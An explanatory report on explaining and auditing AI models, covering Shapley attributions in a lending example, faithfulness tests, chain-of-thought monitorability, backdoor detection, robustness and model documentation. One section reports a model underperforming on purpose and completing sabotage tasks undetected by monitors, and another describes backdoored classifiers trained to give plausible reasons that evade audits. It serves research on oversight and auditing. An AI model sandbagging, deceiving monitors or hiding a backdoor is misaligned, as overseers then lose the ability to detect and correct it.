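The second bracket is zero in both versions, because the postcode alone determines the decision. For someone in group 1, the interventional version combines her group with a random person's postcode. The expected approval rate stays at 55%, so the first bracket is zero too. The conditional version uses only people who are actually in group 1, 80% of whom are approved. Her group membership therefore gets half the difference between 80% and 55%, which is 12.5 percentage points.

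| Applicant | Version | Credit to postcode | Credit to group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group 1, approved | Interventional | +45 | 0 |
| Group 1, approved | Conditional | +32.5 | +12.5 |
| Group 2, refused | Interventional | −55 | 0 |
| Group 2, refused | Conditional | −42.5 | −12.5 |

Each row adds up to the difference between the decision and the 55% average, as Shapley values should, but only one of the two methods attributes any of that difference to group membership.

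The interventional version gives group membership zero credit, which reflects the fact that the model does not use it. An auditor who took the zero to mean that the groups fare equally well would miss a 50-point gap in approval rates. The conditional version would alert the auditor to a problem, but it might mislead the refused applicant, because the model would have refused her whatever her group. Removing the group field from the form would change neither the decisions nor the gap. The conditional credit for group membership differs by only 25 points between the groups, half the true gap, because the postcode gets the rest. The auditor could find the full gap by comparing the groups' approval rates.

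Low importance of a sensitive field is neither sufficient nor necessary for equal approval rates, though Deck, Schoeffer and colleagues (2023) found in *A Critical Survey on Fairness Benefits of Explainable AI* that some researchers treat it as a guarantee. The postcode model shows why it isn't sufficient. To see why it isn't necessary, suppose incomes run evenly from 40,000 to 80,000 in group 1 and from 20,000 to 60,000 in group 2. A lender that approves the better-paid half of each group has equal approval rates, but only by using group membership. It approves a person in group 2 who earns 50,000 and refuses a person in group 1 who earns the same. Deck and colleagues also warn that LIME and SHAP, like many popular methods, do not account for correlations between fields.

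### Testing whether an explanation is faithful

Some explanation methods fail to show what a model's decision was based on. In 2018, Julius Adebayo and colleagues proposed a sanity check for methods meant to highlight the parts of a photograph that mattered to an image classifier. They replaced the classifier's trained weights with random numbers, which erased what it had learned, and ran each method again. Some methods highlighted almost the same parts as before, so their results revealed little about what the classifier had learned. A method that passes this check can still describe the model badly, because the check only tests whether the explanation depends on the model.

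According to Sarpong and Commey, Krishna and colleagues (2022) later compared six explanation methods on four tasks and found that the median rank correlation between two explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5. A rank correlation is 1 when both methods put the fields in the same order and about 0 when the orders are unrelated. Krishna and colleagues called this low agreement between methods the disagreement problem.

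Sarpong and Commey think that "which explanation is correct?" is usually the wrong question, because each method makes different assumptions. They propose a ten-item checklist for researchers to report those assumptions. This is a good answer for the two Shapley versions, which measure different things, but a lender that may choose its method for a refusal notice can look for the reasons that are hardest to contest. Deck and colleagues cite several studies showing that explanations can be made to hide a model's bias.

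An auditor can test an explanation by changing the input and checking whether the model responds as the explanation implies. But Shanklin and colleagues prove that three standard criteria for such tests can rank the same two explanations in opposite orders. A small example illustrates two of these criteria. Suppose a model's score for refusing an applicant is 0.5 if she has a low income, no job or both, plus 0.3 if she has missed a payment. An applicant with all three problems scores 0.8. One explanation names her low income and another names the missed payment.

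- *Sufficiency* keeps only the named reason and checks how much of the score remains. Low income alone gives 0.5 and the missed payment alone gives 0.3, so low income is the better explanation.
- *Comprehensiveness* removes the named reason and checks how far the score falls. Without the low income, the score stays at 0.8 because she still has no job. Without the missed payment, it falls to 0.5, so the missed payment is the better explanation.

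The third criterion, infidelity, applies to explanations that give each field a number. It measures how badly those numbers predict the change in the model's score when someone alters the input in many random ways.

Shanklin and colleagues argue that "faithful" is an incomplete requirement, and that people have to specify what it means for the explanation's purpose. In this example, an applicant who wants to know which single improvement would help her should prefer comprehensiveness, since a higher income alone would not help. The researchers also examined a US bank's proposed procedure for writing refusal notices, which uses a version of Shapley values to choose the reasons. The legal setting justified some of the procedure's design choices but left others open.

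Benchmarks from 2026 suggest that the usual explanation methods do better than chance, though sometimes not by much. *Metamorphic Testing with the Rashomon Set* (2026) scored explanations by a rank correlation on which random importance scores get about 0. SHAP scored 0.63 and LIME 0.71 on California house prices, but they scored only 0.29 and 0.31 on wine quality. The paper links the lower scores to correlations among the wine's 11 chemical measurements, and the fields in credit applications are correlated too.

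Results are also weak for the internals of language models. *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (2026) compared SHAP scores for 116 features with the effects of steering each one. The scores correlated at 0.26 to 0.28 with how much a feature mattered, but did not significantly predict whether it pushed the output up or down. For a linear probe, the probe's own weights predicted that direction better, with a correlation of 0.41. In a refusal notice, getting the direction wrong would mean telling an applicant that something had helped her when it counted against her.

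*Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) requires explanations to meet two conditions, agreement and validity. Agreement means that the explanation's scores predict what happens when someone changes the input or an internal concept. Gradient-based methods fail this condition because a gradient measures the response to a tiny change, and people usually ask about larger ones. Methods that delete or replace parts of the input fail on validity because they compare the input with one unlike the model's training data.

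An inspector can use unreliable explanations without trusting them by testing their claims on the model. *Towards Faithful Agentic XAI* (2026) separates out the claims that can be settled this way. The inspector can test "You would have been approved with an income of 31,000" by submitting the same application with that income. "Income accounts for 40% of the decision" can't be tested like this, because its truth depends on the method used to assign importance to each input. The paper uses methods such as SHAP to suggest claims, then tests them with queries. The results are less general, since each query settles a claim about one change to one input. The approach also suits the postcode model, where an explanation that attributes a decision entirely to postcode should prompt the inspector to check who lives there.

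### A language model's written reasoning

Many language models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. This text may leave out how the model reached its answer, even though it reads like an explanation. In Karvonen and Marks's study of résumé-screening models, race and gender changed the models' decisions but never appeared in their reasoning.

A common test adds a hint about the answer to the question a model is given. If the hint changes the model's answer, a faithful chain of thought should mention it. *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* (2026) cites a 2025 study by Chen and colleagues in which reasoning models acknowledged using a hint in only 1–20% of cases. It also cites Young (2026), who measured faithfulness of 40% to 90% across 12 models with public weights and found that training method predicted faithfulness better than model size did. The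 two studies used different tests, so their figures don't show an improvement over time. In another experiment the paper cites, training that rewarded only correct answers lowered faithfulness by 10 to 14 points while accuracy held steady. This is to be expected if a misleading chain of thought earns the same reward as an honest one.

Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, object that tests like these only look for failures, and that the failures become rarer as models improve. They measured instead whether explanations help an observer predict what a model will do. A model first answered a question, such as whether a patient with a certain profile has heart disease, and explained its answer. Five other language models then predicted its answer for a similar patient who differed in one or two respects. They did this once without the explanation and once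 with it. The score is the share of the possible improvement that the explanation delivered:

$$\text{gain} = \frac{\text{accuracy with explanation} - \text{accuracy without}}{1 - \text{accuracy without}}$$

If the observers were right 70% of the time without the explanation and 79% with it, the gain would be 0.09/0.30, or 30%.

Mayne and colleagues tested 18 models on 7,000 pairs of questions. The gain ranged from 11% to 37% across models and was similar when the observers read the chain of thought instead of the explanation written for the user. Explanations by a different model that had given the same answer helped less, even when that model was stronger. So the models seem to have some information about their own decisions that outsiders lack. Still, even the best explanations left about two thirds of the observers' errors in place.

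About 6% to 15% of explanations, depending on the model, led all five observers to the wrong prediction. One of these came from OpenAI's GPT-5.2, in a dilemma about a car that would kill four men if it went straight on and four women if it swerved. The model chose to go straight on, citing a principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the sexes, the model chose to swerve into the men. Someone who had read only the first answer would have concluded that sex played no part. This example doesn't seem to be typical. On a task about predicting people's incomes, misleading explanations were about 1.4 times as common when the two profiles differed in education, but no more common when they differed in sex or race. Mayne and colleagues think that models mostly struggle to describe how they use the details most relevant to the task.

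For safety, it matters more how well a chain of thought would reveal a model's bad intentions, which is called the model's monitorability. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published with GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, reports that Astra is less monitorable than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra is better at controlling what it writes in its chain of thought and less likely to include incriminating information. When OpenAI pushed it to evade the monitors, it could deliberately underperform in tests without being detected, and it sometimes completed certain sabotage tasks unnoticed. The model's system card calls the decrease in monitorability "substantial", as quoted in The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model*.

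These findings come largely from tests in which OpenAI told the model to evade monitoring, so they measure Astra's ability to do so rather than its tendency. OpenAI also found no sign of hidden messages in ordinary-looking text, and it reports that Astra is less likely than its predecessor to violate safety and security restrictions. But ability matters when someone wants to use a clean chain of thought as evidence. If a monitor never raises a false alarm, a clean record cuts the odds of sabotage by a factor of 20 when the monitor catches 95% of sabotage, but only by a factor of 2 when it catches half. OpenAI concludes that auditors need methods beyond reading the chain of thought.

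According to Gizmodo, several OpenAI researchers, including the chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, had already co-written a 2025 paper that called the chain of thought a valuable but "fragile" way to monitor AI agents. Fortune (2026) reports that Astra's looped transformer architecture, which passes activations through the same layers repeatedly, alarmed several safety experts. They worried less about Astra than about the precedent, since other companies might extend the technique until people can't read any of a model's reasoning. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who now runs a forecasting organisation, urged Pachocki to lead work on an industry-wide standard for monitorability.

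### Explanations as a warning sign

An auditor can learn something from an explanation without assuming that it is faithful. Liu and Zou (2026), in *When Explanations Betray Backdoors*, tested this on language models that sort texts into categories, such as toxic or harmless. Each model had a backdoor that made it choose an attacker's preferred category when a text contained a hidden trigger. Otherwise, the model worked normally. The auditor had only black-box access and didn't know the trigger, but could ask for a short reason with each answer.

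Liu and Zou measured how closely a model's stated reason for its answer followed the wording of the text. When a model correctly calls a film review negative, its reason usually mentions something the reviewer complained about. But when a trigger forces the answer, the text may contain nothing to support it, and the reason follows the text less closely. They used 256 clean texts to decide how weak the match had to be to count as suspicious.

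The tests covered 40 combinations of base model, dataset and type of attack. In 39 of them, the measure separated triggered texts from clean ones with an AUC of at least 0.94. In 37, fewer than 2% of triggered texts were assigned the attacker's category without the audit flagging them. The audit never flagged more than 3.7% of clean texts. In the worst case, the AUC was 0.75 and half the triggered texts got past the audit. Even so, the results are strong overall for a method that uses one query per text.

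The first audit's result depended on attackers who had ignored the explanations. On one dataset of news articles, Liu and Zou also trained the backdoored models to give reasons that looked well grounded, and the AUC fell to between 0.37 and 0.57, which is no better than guessing. A second audit used more queries to check whether the evidence the model quoted would support its answer by itself. This raised the AUC to between 0.63 and 0.67, but with a cutoff that flagged 10% of clean texts, it still missed 46% to 63% of triggered texts. Liu and Zou call explanations "useful traces, not certificates". They recommend using the first audit to pick out suspicious texts for human review, and don't think the second is strong enough to block attacks automatically.

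### How explanations affect people's judgements of fairness

A faithful explanation still has to help the person who reads it. In 2019, Jonathan Dodge and colleagues showed people four styles of explanation for a model that predicts whether defendants will reoffend, and asked them how fair its decisions were. Some styles were better at exposing unfairness in the model as a whole, and others unfair treatment in a particular case. Deck and colleagues cite this study as evidence that some explanations can help people recognise unfairness, although the effect depends heavily on context.

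In a 2024 study by Schoeffer, De-Arteaga and Kühl, who also worked on Deck's survey, participants read short biographies and guessed each person's occupation with the help of an AI model's recommendation. The explanations highlighted the words that had influenced the model, but they didn't help participants tell correct recommendations from incorrect ones. Participants tended to override recommendations that matched gender stereotypes when the highlighted words were obviously gendered, but to accept them, including the wrong ones, when the words seemed relevant to the job.

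Given that result, an explanation of the postcode model that lists a respectable reason and gives group membership no weight would probably reassure people. The explanation would be true, but the parity gap would still be 50 points.

Other studies in the survey suggest that people's sense of fairness often depends on things that have little to do with the model. Shulner-Tal and colleagues (2022) found that it depended mainly on whether the decision was favourable, and that people tended to regard unfavourable decisions as unfair whatever the explanation. Angerschmid and colleagues (2022) found that explanations could raise trust and perceived fairness even when the scenario had presented the model as unfair. In one study, however, explanations that helped people understand a biased distribution made them rate the model as less fair, as useful explanations should. Deck and colleagues argue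 that the goal should be for people to judge a system fair only when it is.

Their survey covers 175 articles, which they gathered from a search in September 2022. They sort the claimed benefits of explanations into seven kinds.

| Claim about explanations | What Deck and colleagues found |
|---|---|
| They help to achieve fairness in general | Too vague. Approval statistics can show parity without any explanation, and an understandable model can be unfair |
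| They help people to report whether a model is fair | They can show that a model uses a sensitive field, which does not settle whether groups fare equally |
| They help people to find the causes of unfairness | The answer depends on a definition of unfairness that researchers often leave unstated |
| They help people to reduce unfairness | Some methods make a model rely less on sensitive fields, but correlated fields can take their place, and the change can make outcomes less fair |
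| They help people to judge fairness | Certain types help in certain contexts, and explanations can also mislead |
| They make people see a model as fairer | There is some evidence that people feel better informed. Results on whether the process and outcomes seem fairer are mostly inconclusive |
| They help people to apply their own idea of fairness | The evidence suggests limited practical benefits, and people often rely on the model too much or too little |

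Explanations can also create unfairness. If LIME's formula matches the model's answers for 95% of applicants in one group and 80% in another, the second group gets less accurate reasons for its refusals. Deck and colleagues discuss research on this problem, and *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026) argues that such research should be its own field. The survey also argues that post-hoc methods with black-box access cannot reliably certify the fairness of the model they approximate.

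Few benefits have been established, partly because researchers rarely test explanations on people. *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans* (2025) searched 18,254 papers on explainable AI and found 128 (0.7%) that included any human evaluation. The keyword search may have missed some, but it would have had to miss about 1,700 for the true share to reach 10%.

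## How do robustness and explainability depend on each other?

A refused applicant would have little confidence in the reason she was given if an almost identical applicant was given a completely different reason. Explanations therefore need some robustness too, and people often assume that a robust model would provide it. NIST claims that transparency, explainability and interpretability support each other, but does not include robustness in that claim. Kowald and colleagues discuss robustness and explainability as separate requirements, each with its own evaluation methods. Researchers have tested the link between robustness and explainability in both directions, mostly on image classifiers.

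### A steady output with an unsteady explanation

Consider a function that returns the larger of two inputs:

$$f(x_1, x_2) = \max(x_1, x_2)$$

A model with two inputs is very robust if its output never changes by more than the larger of the changes in those inputs. Its gradient can still jump, and many explanation methods use the gradient to measure how much each input matters.

| Inputs | Output | Gradient | Input that gets the credit |
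|---|---|---|---|
| (1.00, 0.99) | 1.00 | (1, 0) | $x_1$ alone |
| (1.00, 1.01) | 1.01 | (0, 1) | $x_2$ alone |

Suppose $x_1$ measures an applicant's debts, $x_2$ measures her missed payments, and the lender scores risk by the worse of the two. These two applicants' risk scores differ by only 0.01, but a gradient-based explanation attributes the first score to debts and the second to missed payments.

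Both gradients are correct. At the first point, a tiny increase in $x_1$ raises the output and a tiny increase in $x_2$ has no effect. But raising $x_2$ by 0.02 does change the output, so it would be a mistake to conclude that $x_2$ doesn't matter.

The jump depends partly on the explanation method. Shapley values, with 0 in place of each missing input, give credits of 0.505 and 0.495 at the first point and 0.50 and 0.51 at the second. It also depends on the function's sharp corner. A rounded version is

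$$f_t(x_1, x_2) = t \ln\left(e^{x_1/t} + e^{x_2/t}\right)$$

With $t = 0.1$, the gradient gives $x_1$ about 52% of the credit at the first point and 48% at the second, but the output is up to 0.07 too high.

For a small change $\delta$ in the inputs of a smooth function,

$$\nabla f(x+\delta) - \nabla f(x) \approx H\delta$$

where $H$ is the matrix of second derivatives, which measures how sharply the function bends. A robust output requires a function that isn't too steep, while a stable gradient requires one that doesn't bend too sharply. The maximum meets the first condition and fails the second. Many real networks have a great number of such corners, since $\max(x_1, x_2)$ equals $x_1 + \text{ReLU}(x_2 - x_1)$ and each ReLU unit can add one.

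In *Interpretation of Neural Networks is Fragile*, Ghorbani, Abid and Zou (2017) took 512 photographs that a network classified correctly and searched for changes too small to see that would alter the explanation but not the label. In one photo of a truck, they moved the highlighted area from the truck to a cloud above it. Even with random noise of 8 brightness levels per pixel, fewer than 30% of the 1,000 most important pixels, on average, stayed in the top 1,000.

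Ghorbani and colleagues stress that the explanation methods worked as intended, because the network's sensitivity really had changed. But this wouldn't help a doctor who uses the highlighted area to decide where to take a biopsy. They also found that the change most disruptive to an explanation can be quite different from the one most disruptive to the prediction, so a test of the prediction's robustness may miss a fragile explanation.

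### Gradients that people can read

Robust models do seem to have one advantage for explanation. Adversarial training makes a model resist small changes by training it on the worst ones. For each training photo $x$ with label $y$, the computer searches for the change $\delta$, of at most $\varepsilon$ per pixel, that most increases the model's error $L$. It then adjusts the weights $\theta$ to reduce the error on the altered photos:

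$$\min_\theta\ \mathbb{E}\left[\max_{|\delta_i| \le \varepsilon} L(x+\delta,\, y;\, \theta)\right]$$

In *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018) trained networks adversarially and visualized their gradients. The gradients followed edges and outlines, while those of ordinary networks looked like noise. The researchers also altered photos to increase each network's error as much as possible, making much larger changes than in training. The photos altered for robust networks began to look like another category, such as a different animal, while those altered for ordinary networks looked like the original with noise added.

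Tsipras and colleagues' evidence that the gradients are readable consists of pictures of them. Nobody rated the gradients or used them for a task, and Tsipras and colleagues call these experiments "only exploratory".

Etmann, Lunz and colleagues (2019), in *On the Connection Between Adversarial Robustness and Saliency Map Interpretability*, replaced visual impressions with a measure. Their alignment score is high when the gradient $g$ of the predicted category's score resembles the photo $x$:

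$$\alpha(x) = \frac{|x \cdot g|}{\|g\|}$$

For a model that classifies by the sign of a weighted sum, the alignment equals the size of the smallest change that flips the decision. For example, a photo might have two pixels, with values (3, 4). If the weights are (1, 0), the sum is 3, and lowering the first pixel by 3 brings the sum to zero, where the decision flips. The alignment is also 3. If the weights are (0.6, 0.8), they point in the same direction as the photo, and both the alignment and the smallest change rise to 5. The two are no longer equal once the model adds a constant to the sum. Subtracting 2 from the first sum leaves the alignment at 3 but reduces the smallest change to 1.

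Etmann and colleagues then trained neural networks with different penalties on steep gradients, which is another way to make them robust. On ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, networks with higher median robustness had higher median alignment. On handwritten digits, alignment rose with robustness and then levelled off. For individual images, robustness and alignment were strongly correlated on the digits but not visibly correlated on ImageNet. So the link holds between networks on average, but an auditor can't use it to predict whether the explanation of a particular photograph will be readable.

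Alignment also measures readability imperfectly. The gaps in a 3 help distinguish it from an 8, so a good explanation might highlight them. But if the gaps are black pixels with value 0, highlighting them adds nothing to the numerator and lowers the score by making $\|g\|$ larger. *Learning Adversarially Robust Representations via Worst-Case Mutual Information Maximization* (2020) reports less noisy gradient pictures with another robust training method, but this evidence again comes from judging the pictures by eye. The experiments therefore show that robust image classifiers tend to have gradients that look more like the photos, but not that these gradients help people make better decisions.

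### Why it happens and what it costs

Tsipras and colleagues explain the effect with a made-up classification task. One strong signal, either $+1$ or $-1$, matches the right answer 95% of the time. There are also many weak signals, say 10,000, each leaning towards the right answer by only 0.04 on average, with random variation of about 1. A single weak signal is nearly useless, but the average of all of them has the same 0.04 lean and varies by only about 0.01, so it gives the right answer more than 99.9% of the time.

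Ordinary training therefore produces a model that relies mostly on the weak signals. An attacker who can shift every signal by 0.08 moves the weak signals' average from 0.04 to $-0.04$, which makes the model almost always wrong. The same shift barely affects the strong signal. Adversarial training makes the model ignore the weak signals, and it is then right 95% of the time with or without the attack.

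This would also explain the pictures. The ordinary model's gradient is spread over 10,000 faint signals, which a person would see as noise, while the robust model's gradient contains only the strong signal. Tsipras and colleagues add that people already ignore the small pixel changes used in training, so training a model to ignore them too should make it rely on features that people recognise.

Tsipras and colleagues prove that no model can be both highly accurate and robust in this task. A model with 99% ordinary accuracy gets at most 19% right under attack. They also measured a trade-off on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photos in ten categories. The table gives the percentage of photos the networks classified correctly.

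| Largest change per pixel (of 255 levels) | Ordinary training, unaltered photos | Adversarial training, unaltered photos | Ordinary training, attacked photos | Adversarial training, attacked photos |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 92.2 | 89.6 | 1.0 | 69.9 |
| 4 | 92.2 | 86.5 | 0.1 | 57.8 |
| 8 | 92.2 | 79.6 | 0.0 | 41.9 |

Researchers disagree about whether making a model more robust must make it less accurate. *Disentangling Adversarial Robustness and Generalization* (2018) objects that the attacks in the made-up task don't count as adversarial examples under the paper's definition. The objection seems fair, because the attack gives the weak signals the values they would have if the other answer were right. *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness* (2020) argues that the trade-off in image classification is "not intrinsic", because photos from different categories in the usual benchmarks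 are far enough apart for a model to be both accurate and robust. If so, better training methods could reduce the loss of accuracy. Tsipras and colleagues themselves found that adversarial training can improve accuracy when there are few training examples.

Models that people can read may face a similar trade-off. In tests of a simple risk score, *Connecting Interpretability and Robustness in Decision Trees through Separation* (2021) found that raising a noise setting made the model more robust but less accurate, and shortened its explanations.

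The survey *A.I. Robustness* (2022) also describes research in which adversarial training could create severe differences in accuracy and robustness between groups of data. A lender that trained its model this way to get clearer explanations would need to recheck the model's error rates for each group.

### Explanations that expose shortcuts

Explanations can, in turn, help people find out why a model will fail when conditions change. One common reason is a shortcut, a cue that predicts the right answer in the training data but has no real connection to it. Researchers often call relying on shortcuts the Clever Hans effect, after a horse that seemed to understand human language. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) recounts that Hans was reading the questioner's facial expressions and couldn't answer when he couldn't see the person's face.

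Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019), in *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn*, found such a shortcut in a classifier that recognised horses with high accuracy. Their method divided the model's output among the pixels and drew the shares as a heatmap. On some horse photos, the heatmap was brightest in the lower left corner, where a small tag named the photo's source. About a fifth of the horse photos had such a tag. The test photos came from the same collection, so high accuracy on them did not reveal the shortcut.

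They then tested this explanation by changing the photos. Cutting out the tag made the classifier much less confident in the label "horse". Adding the tag to a photo of a Ferrari changed its output from "car" to "horse". These tests required only black-box access, but without the heatmap nobody would have had much reason to try them.

People can't read thousands of heatmaps, so Lapuschkin and colleagues also wrote a program that sorts similar ones into groups. For a neural network trained on the same collection, the program put the heatmaps of some aeroplane photos in a group of their own. The network was relying partly on the padding added at the edges to make each photo square, which was usually plain blue on aeroplane photos. The team had missed this when they inspected heatmaps for all 20 categories by hand. Changing the padding strongly affected the network's answers.

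Shortcuts are more dangerous in medicine. Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) used 158,323 chest X-rays from three institutions to study how well networks trained to detect pneumonia work at other hospitals (*Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*). *Confounding variables can degrade generalization performance of radiological deep learning models* (2018) explains one way these networks can fail. If a hospital uses some scanners mainly for intensive care and others for outpatients, a network can learn to recognise the scanner instead of the disease.

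A model can score well on combined data from several hospitals by using only hospital-specific cues. Suppose hospitals A and B supply equal numbers of X-rays, and 30% of A's show pneumonia but only 1% of B's. A model that recognises only the hospital, and always gives A's patients the higher score, has an AUC of about 0.78 on the combined data. Within either hospital, its AUC is 0.5, the same as guessing. An auditor who tested each hospital separately would discover the problem without any explanation of the model, but would need an explanation, or a lucky guess, to learn which cue in the X-rays identified the hospital.

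### Shortcuts that nobody suspects

Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, tested whether explanations can reveal a shortcut that the user doesn't already suspect. They trained models on hand X-rays, knee X-rays and dog photos. In each dataset, one category had an added cue, which was a hospital tag, a striped pattern or a blurred background. They counted a model as relying on the cue if adding it to images from other categories changed the model's answer to the cue's category more than 85% of the time. They compared these models with ones that ignored the cues.

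When the photo contained a visible cue, methods that score each pixel highlighted it whether the model used the cue or ignored it. The table compares each method's map with an ideal map that marks only the tag, for dog photos containing the tag. A score of 1 means the maps are identical, and Adebayo and colleagues treat anything above 0.75 as high similarity.

| Method | Model relies on the tag | Model ignores the tag |
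|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | 0.71 | 0.76 |
| SmoothGrad (gradients averaged over noisy copies) | 0.76 | 0.73 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.79 | 0.77 |
| Guided backpropagation | 0.88 | 0.81 |

An auditor could hardly tell the good model from the bad one by these maps. The difference was clearer on hand X-rays, where models that relied on the tag scored 0.65 to 0.81 and those that ignored it scored 0.46 to 0.61. When the photos contained no tag, the maps gave no useful sign of the problem, and none of the methods reliably revealed the blurred background.

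The team also asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a model before, to rate from 1 to 5 whether they would recommend a dog-breed classifier for use. Only some participants knew that the model might rely on a shortcut. Among those who didn't know, the median rating for models with a shortcut was 4 without explanations and 3 with any of three kinds of explanation. The explanations made them slightly more cautious but didn't lead them to reject the models. Among those who did know, only one explanation method brought the median down to 2. That method measures how much a concept chosen by the user, such as stripes, affects the model's output, so the user has to think of the right concept first.

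These results seem to conflict with the discovery of the horse tag, which nobody had suspected. They differ partly because Lapuschkin and colleagues studied photos that contained the cue, compared many heatmaps, and checked their suspicions by editing photos. An auditor who looks at a few explanations of photos without the cue has none of these advantages. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) also disputes how general the failure is. It proposes a way to compare all types of explanation method on unknown shortcuts, and argues that some may be effective.

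Using explanations during training can also make a model more robust. *On Saliency Maps and Adversarial Robustness* (2020) uses maps of the important pixels to imitate adversarial training and reports better resistance to attacks across four image datasets. The improvement was larger with more detailed maps.

### Stability in language models

Research from 2025 and 2026 on language models gives some support to the claim that explanations help with robustness. Karvonen and Marks's fix for hiring bias, which used directions in the model's activations, also worked on texts unlike those used to develop it. But Sheshadri and colleagues found that tools for inspecting a model's internals gave their auditing agent no consistent advantage.

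The features that sparse autoencoders find can be unstable, because they depend partly on the random numbers that training starts from. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) compared autoencoders that differed only in this random start. In one test on the language model Llama 3 8B, two autoencoders with about 131,000 features each shared only 30% of their features. They conclude that the features are a useful way of dividing up the activations, but that people shouldn't treat them as a complete list of what the model really uses.

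The stability of a sparse autoencoder's features depends heavily on how many it can use at once. *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) found that about 64% of features were stable when the limit was 64, 56% when it was 128, and almost none when it was 256. Statistics from a single training run predicted which features would be stable with an AUC of 0.87, so an auditor may not have to train several autoencoders to identify them.

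The unstable features may also matter less than their number suggests. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues, 2026) found that stable features carry most of the information needed to reconstruct the activations and predict the model's output. Unstable ones have little effect individually and mostly respond to rare details of wording. Groups of them can still describe something real, because two autoencoders can find the same set of directions and divide it into different features. Similarly, one person can map a flat field using north and east and another using north-east and north-west, and both pairs of axes cover the whole field even though they have no axis in common.

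In all of this work, the language model stayed the same while the explanation changed, so making the language model more robust would not obviously make its features more stable. An auditor who bases a finding on one feature should check that the feature reappears in a second autoencoder, or that steering it changes the model's behaviour.

### Where robustness and explainability separate

A model can be robust without being understandable. Verifiers have proved that a network with 138 million weights keeps its answer when someone slightly alters certain photos, even though nobody can follow the network's calculation. Adversarial training may make it easier to see which pixels matter in a photo, but it doesn't reduce the number of weights or shorten the calculation.

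A readable model can also be fragile. Tsipras and colleagues trained one of the simplest kinds of model, a weighted sum of the pixels, to tell handwritten fives from sevens. It classified 92% of test digits correctly, but only 15% after an attacker changed each pixel by up to a fifth of the brightness range. The gradient of a weighted sum is the same for every input, so this model's explanation is stable. But the explanation also helps the attacker, who can read from the weights which pixels to brighten and which to darken.

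Finally, a stable explanation can be wrong. A method that always highlighted the outlines in a photo would give nearly identical explanations for nearly identical photos, whatever the model did. Some real methods come close to this, since their results barely changed in the 2018 sanity check that replaced a classifier's weights with random numbers. Similarly, a lender could make its refusal notices perfectly stable by always giving credit history as the main reason, even to applicants it refused mainly for other reasons.

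## What does documentation add that neither tests nor explanations supply?

Suppose a lender tells a refused applicant that the main reason was "feature 17". The explanation may be faithful and stable, but neither the applicant nor an inspector can use it without knowing what feature 17 measures. The lender's records might define it as the number of payments missed in the past year, with 0 entered for anyone whose history is unknown. With that definition, the applicant can understand the reason for her refusal, and the inspector can see that people with no payment history get the same value as people who missed no payments that year. The inspector could not have learned this by querying the model.

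You couldn't learn this from the weights either. They determine how much the score changes when feature 17 goes up by one, but what the number means depends on how the lender's staff collected and coded it. Access to records of this kind is a form of outside-the-box access.

Records depend on tests too. A lender can write that its parity gap is below two points, but someone has to measure the gap to verify this. If the lender claims that the model ignores feature 17, someone with the weights could check. Claims about where the training data came from are harder to check, because an auditor normally can't verify them from the model's outputs or weights and has to see the data or trust the developer.

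### What the documents record

Researchers proposed the model card in 2019 as a standard document to accompany a trained model. *"Model Cards for Model Reporting" in 2024* (Kennedy-Mayo and Gord, 2024) lists what a model card covers: basic details, the intended use, the groups and conditions that may affect performance, the metrics, the training and evaluation data, the results, ethical considerations, and caveats. A datasheet describes a dataset, including how and why people collected and processed the data.

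AI companies use the term "system card" for their own reports on new models, such as Anthropic's on Claude, but *System Cards for AI-Based Automated Decision Systems* (Gursoy and Kakadiaris, 2022) uses it for a scorecard that presents the results of a formal audit. The scorecard has 56 criteria covering the data, the model, the code and the system as a whole, from development to assurance.

| Document | Question it helps a verifier answer | How to check its claims |
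|---|---|---|
| Model card | Did anyone test this model for my purpose, on people like mine? | Repeat the tests |
| Datasheet | What does feature 17 measure, and who is missing from the data? | Compare the data with the original records |
| System card (developer's report) | What did the developer look for before release, and what did it find? | Run outside tests on the same version |
| System card (audit scorecard) | Which criteria did an auditor examine, and with what result? | Examine the evidence behind each result |

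Kennedy-Mayo and Gord also discuss models whose decisions nobody can explain well enough for people to contest. For these models, the European expert group's guidelines suggest other measures, such as documenting the data and processes that led to the outcome. This documentation helps an auditor find mistakes in the model's development, but the applicant still doesn't learn why she was refused.

*Fairness Failure in Generative Models is an Evaluation Problem* (2026) argues that none of the established documents focuses on the evaluation protocol, meaning the exact procedure behind a reported result. It proposes "Fairness Cards" that would record details including which prompts the testers used and how they counted refusals. How refusals are counted can decide whether a model looks fair. Suppose testers give a chatbot 100 prompts about each of two groups. It answers all 100 prompts about group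 $a$, and 6 of the answers are insulting. It refuses 40 of the prompts about group $b$, and 6 of its 60 answers are insulting. The rate of insults per prompt is 6% for both groups, but the rate per answer is 6% for group $a$ and 10% for group $b$. Someone who reads only that the test found no difference can't tell which rate the testers used.

### A health model that predicted costs

The best-known fault to come to light through records was in a commercial model of the kind US hospitals and insurers use to choose patients for programmes of extra care. Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019), in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, studied one widely used model at a large academic hospital. They had the model's scores, medical records and insurance claims for 43,539 white and 6,079 Black patients. The hospital automatically identified patients above the 97th percentile of risk for the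 programme and asked the doctors of those above the 55th to consider enrolling them.

Two simple outside tests would not have revealed the problem. Race wasn't an input, so changing only a patient's race could not have changed the score. A comparison of selection rates would even have suggested that the model favoured Black patients. They made up about 12% of the sample but 17.7% of the patients automatically identified. That works out at roughly 4.5% of Black patients and 2.8% of white patients in a given year.

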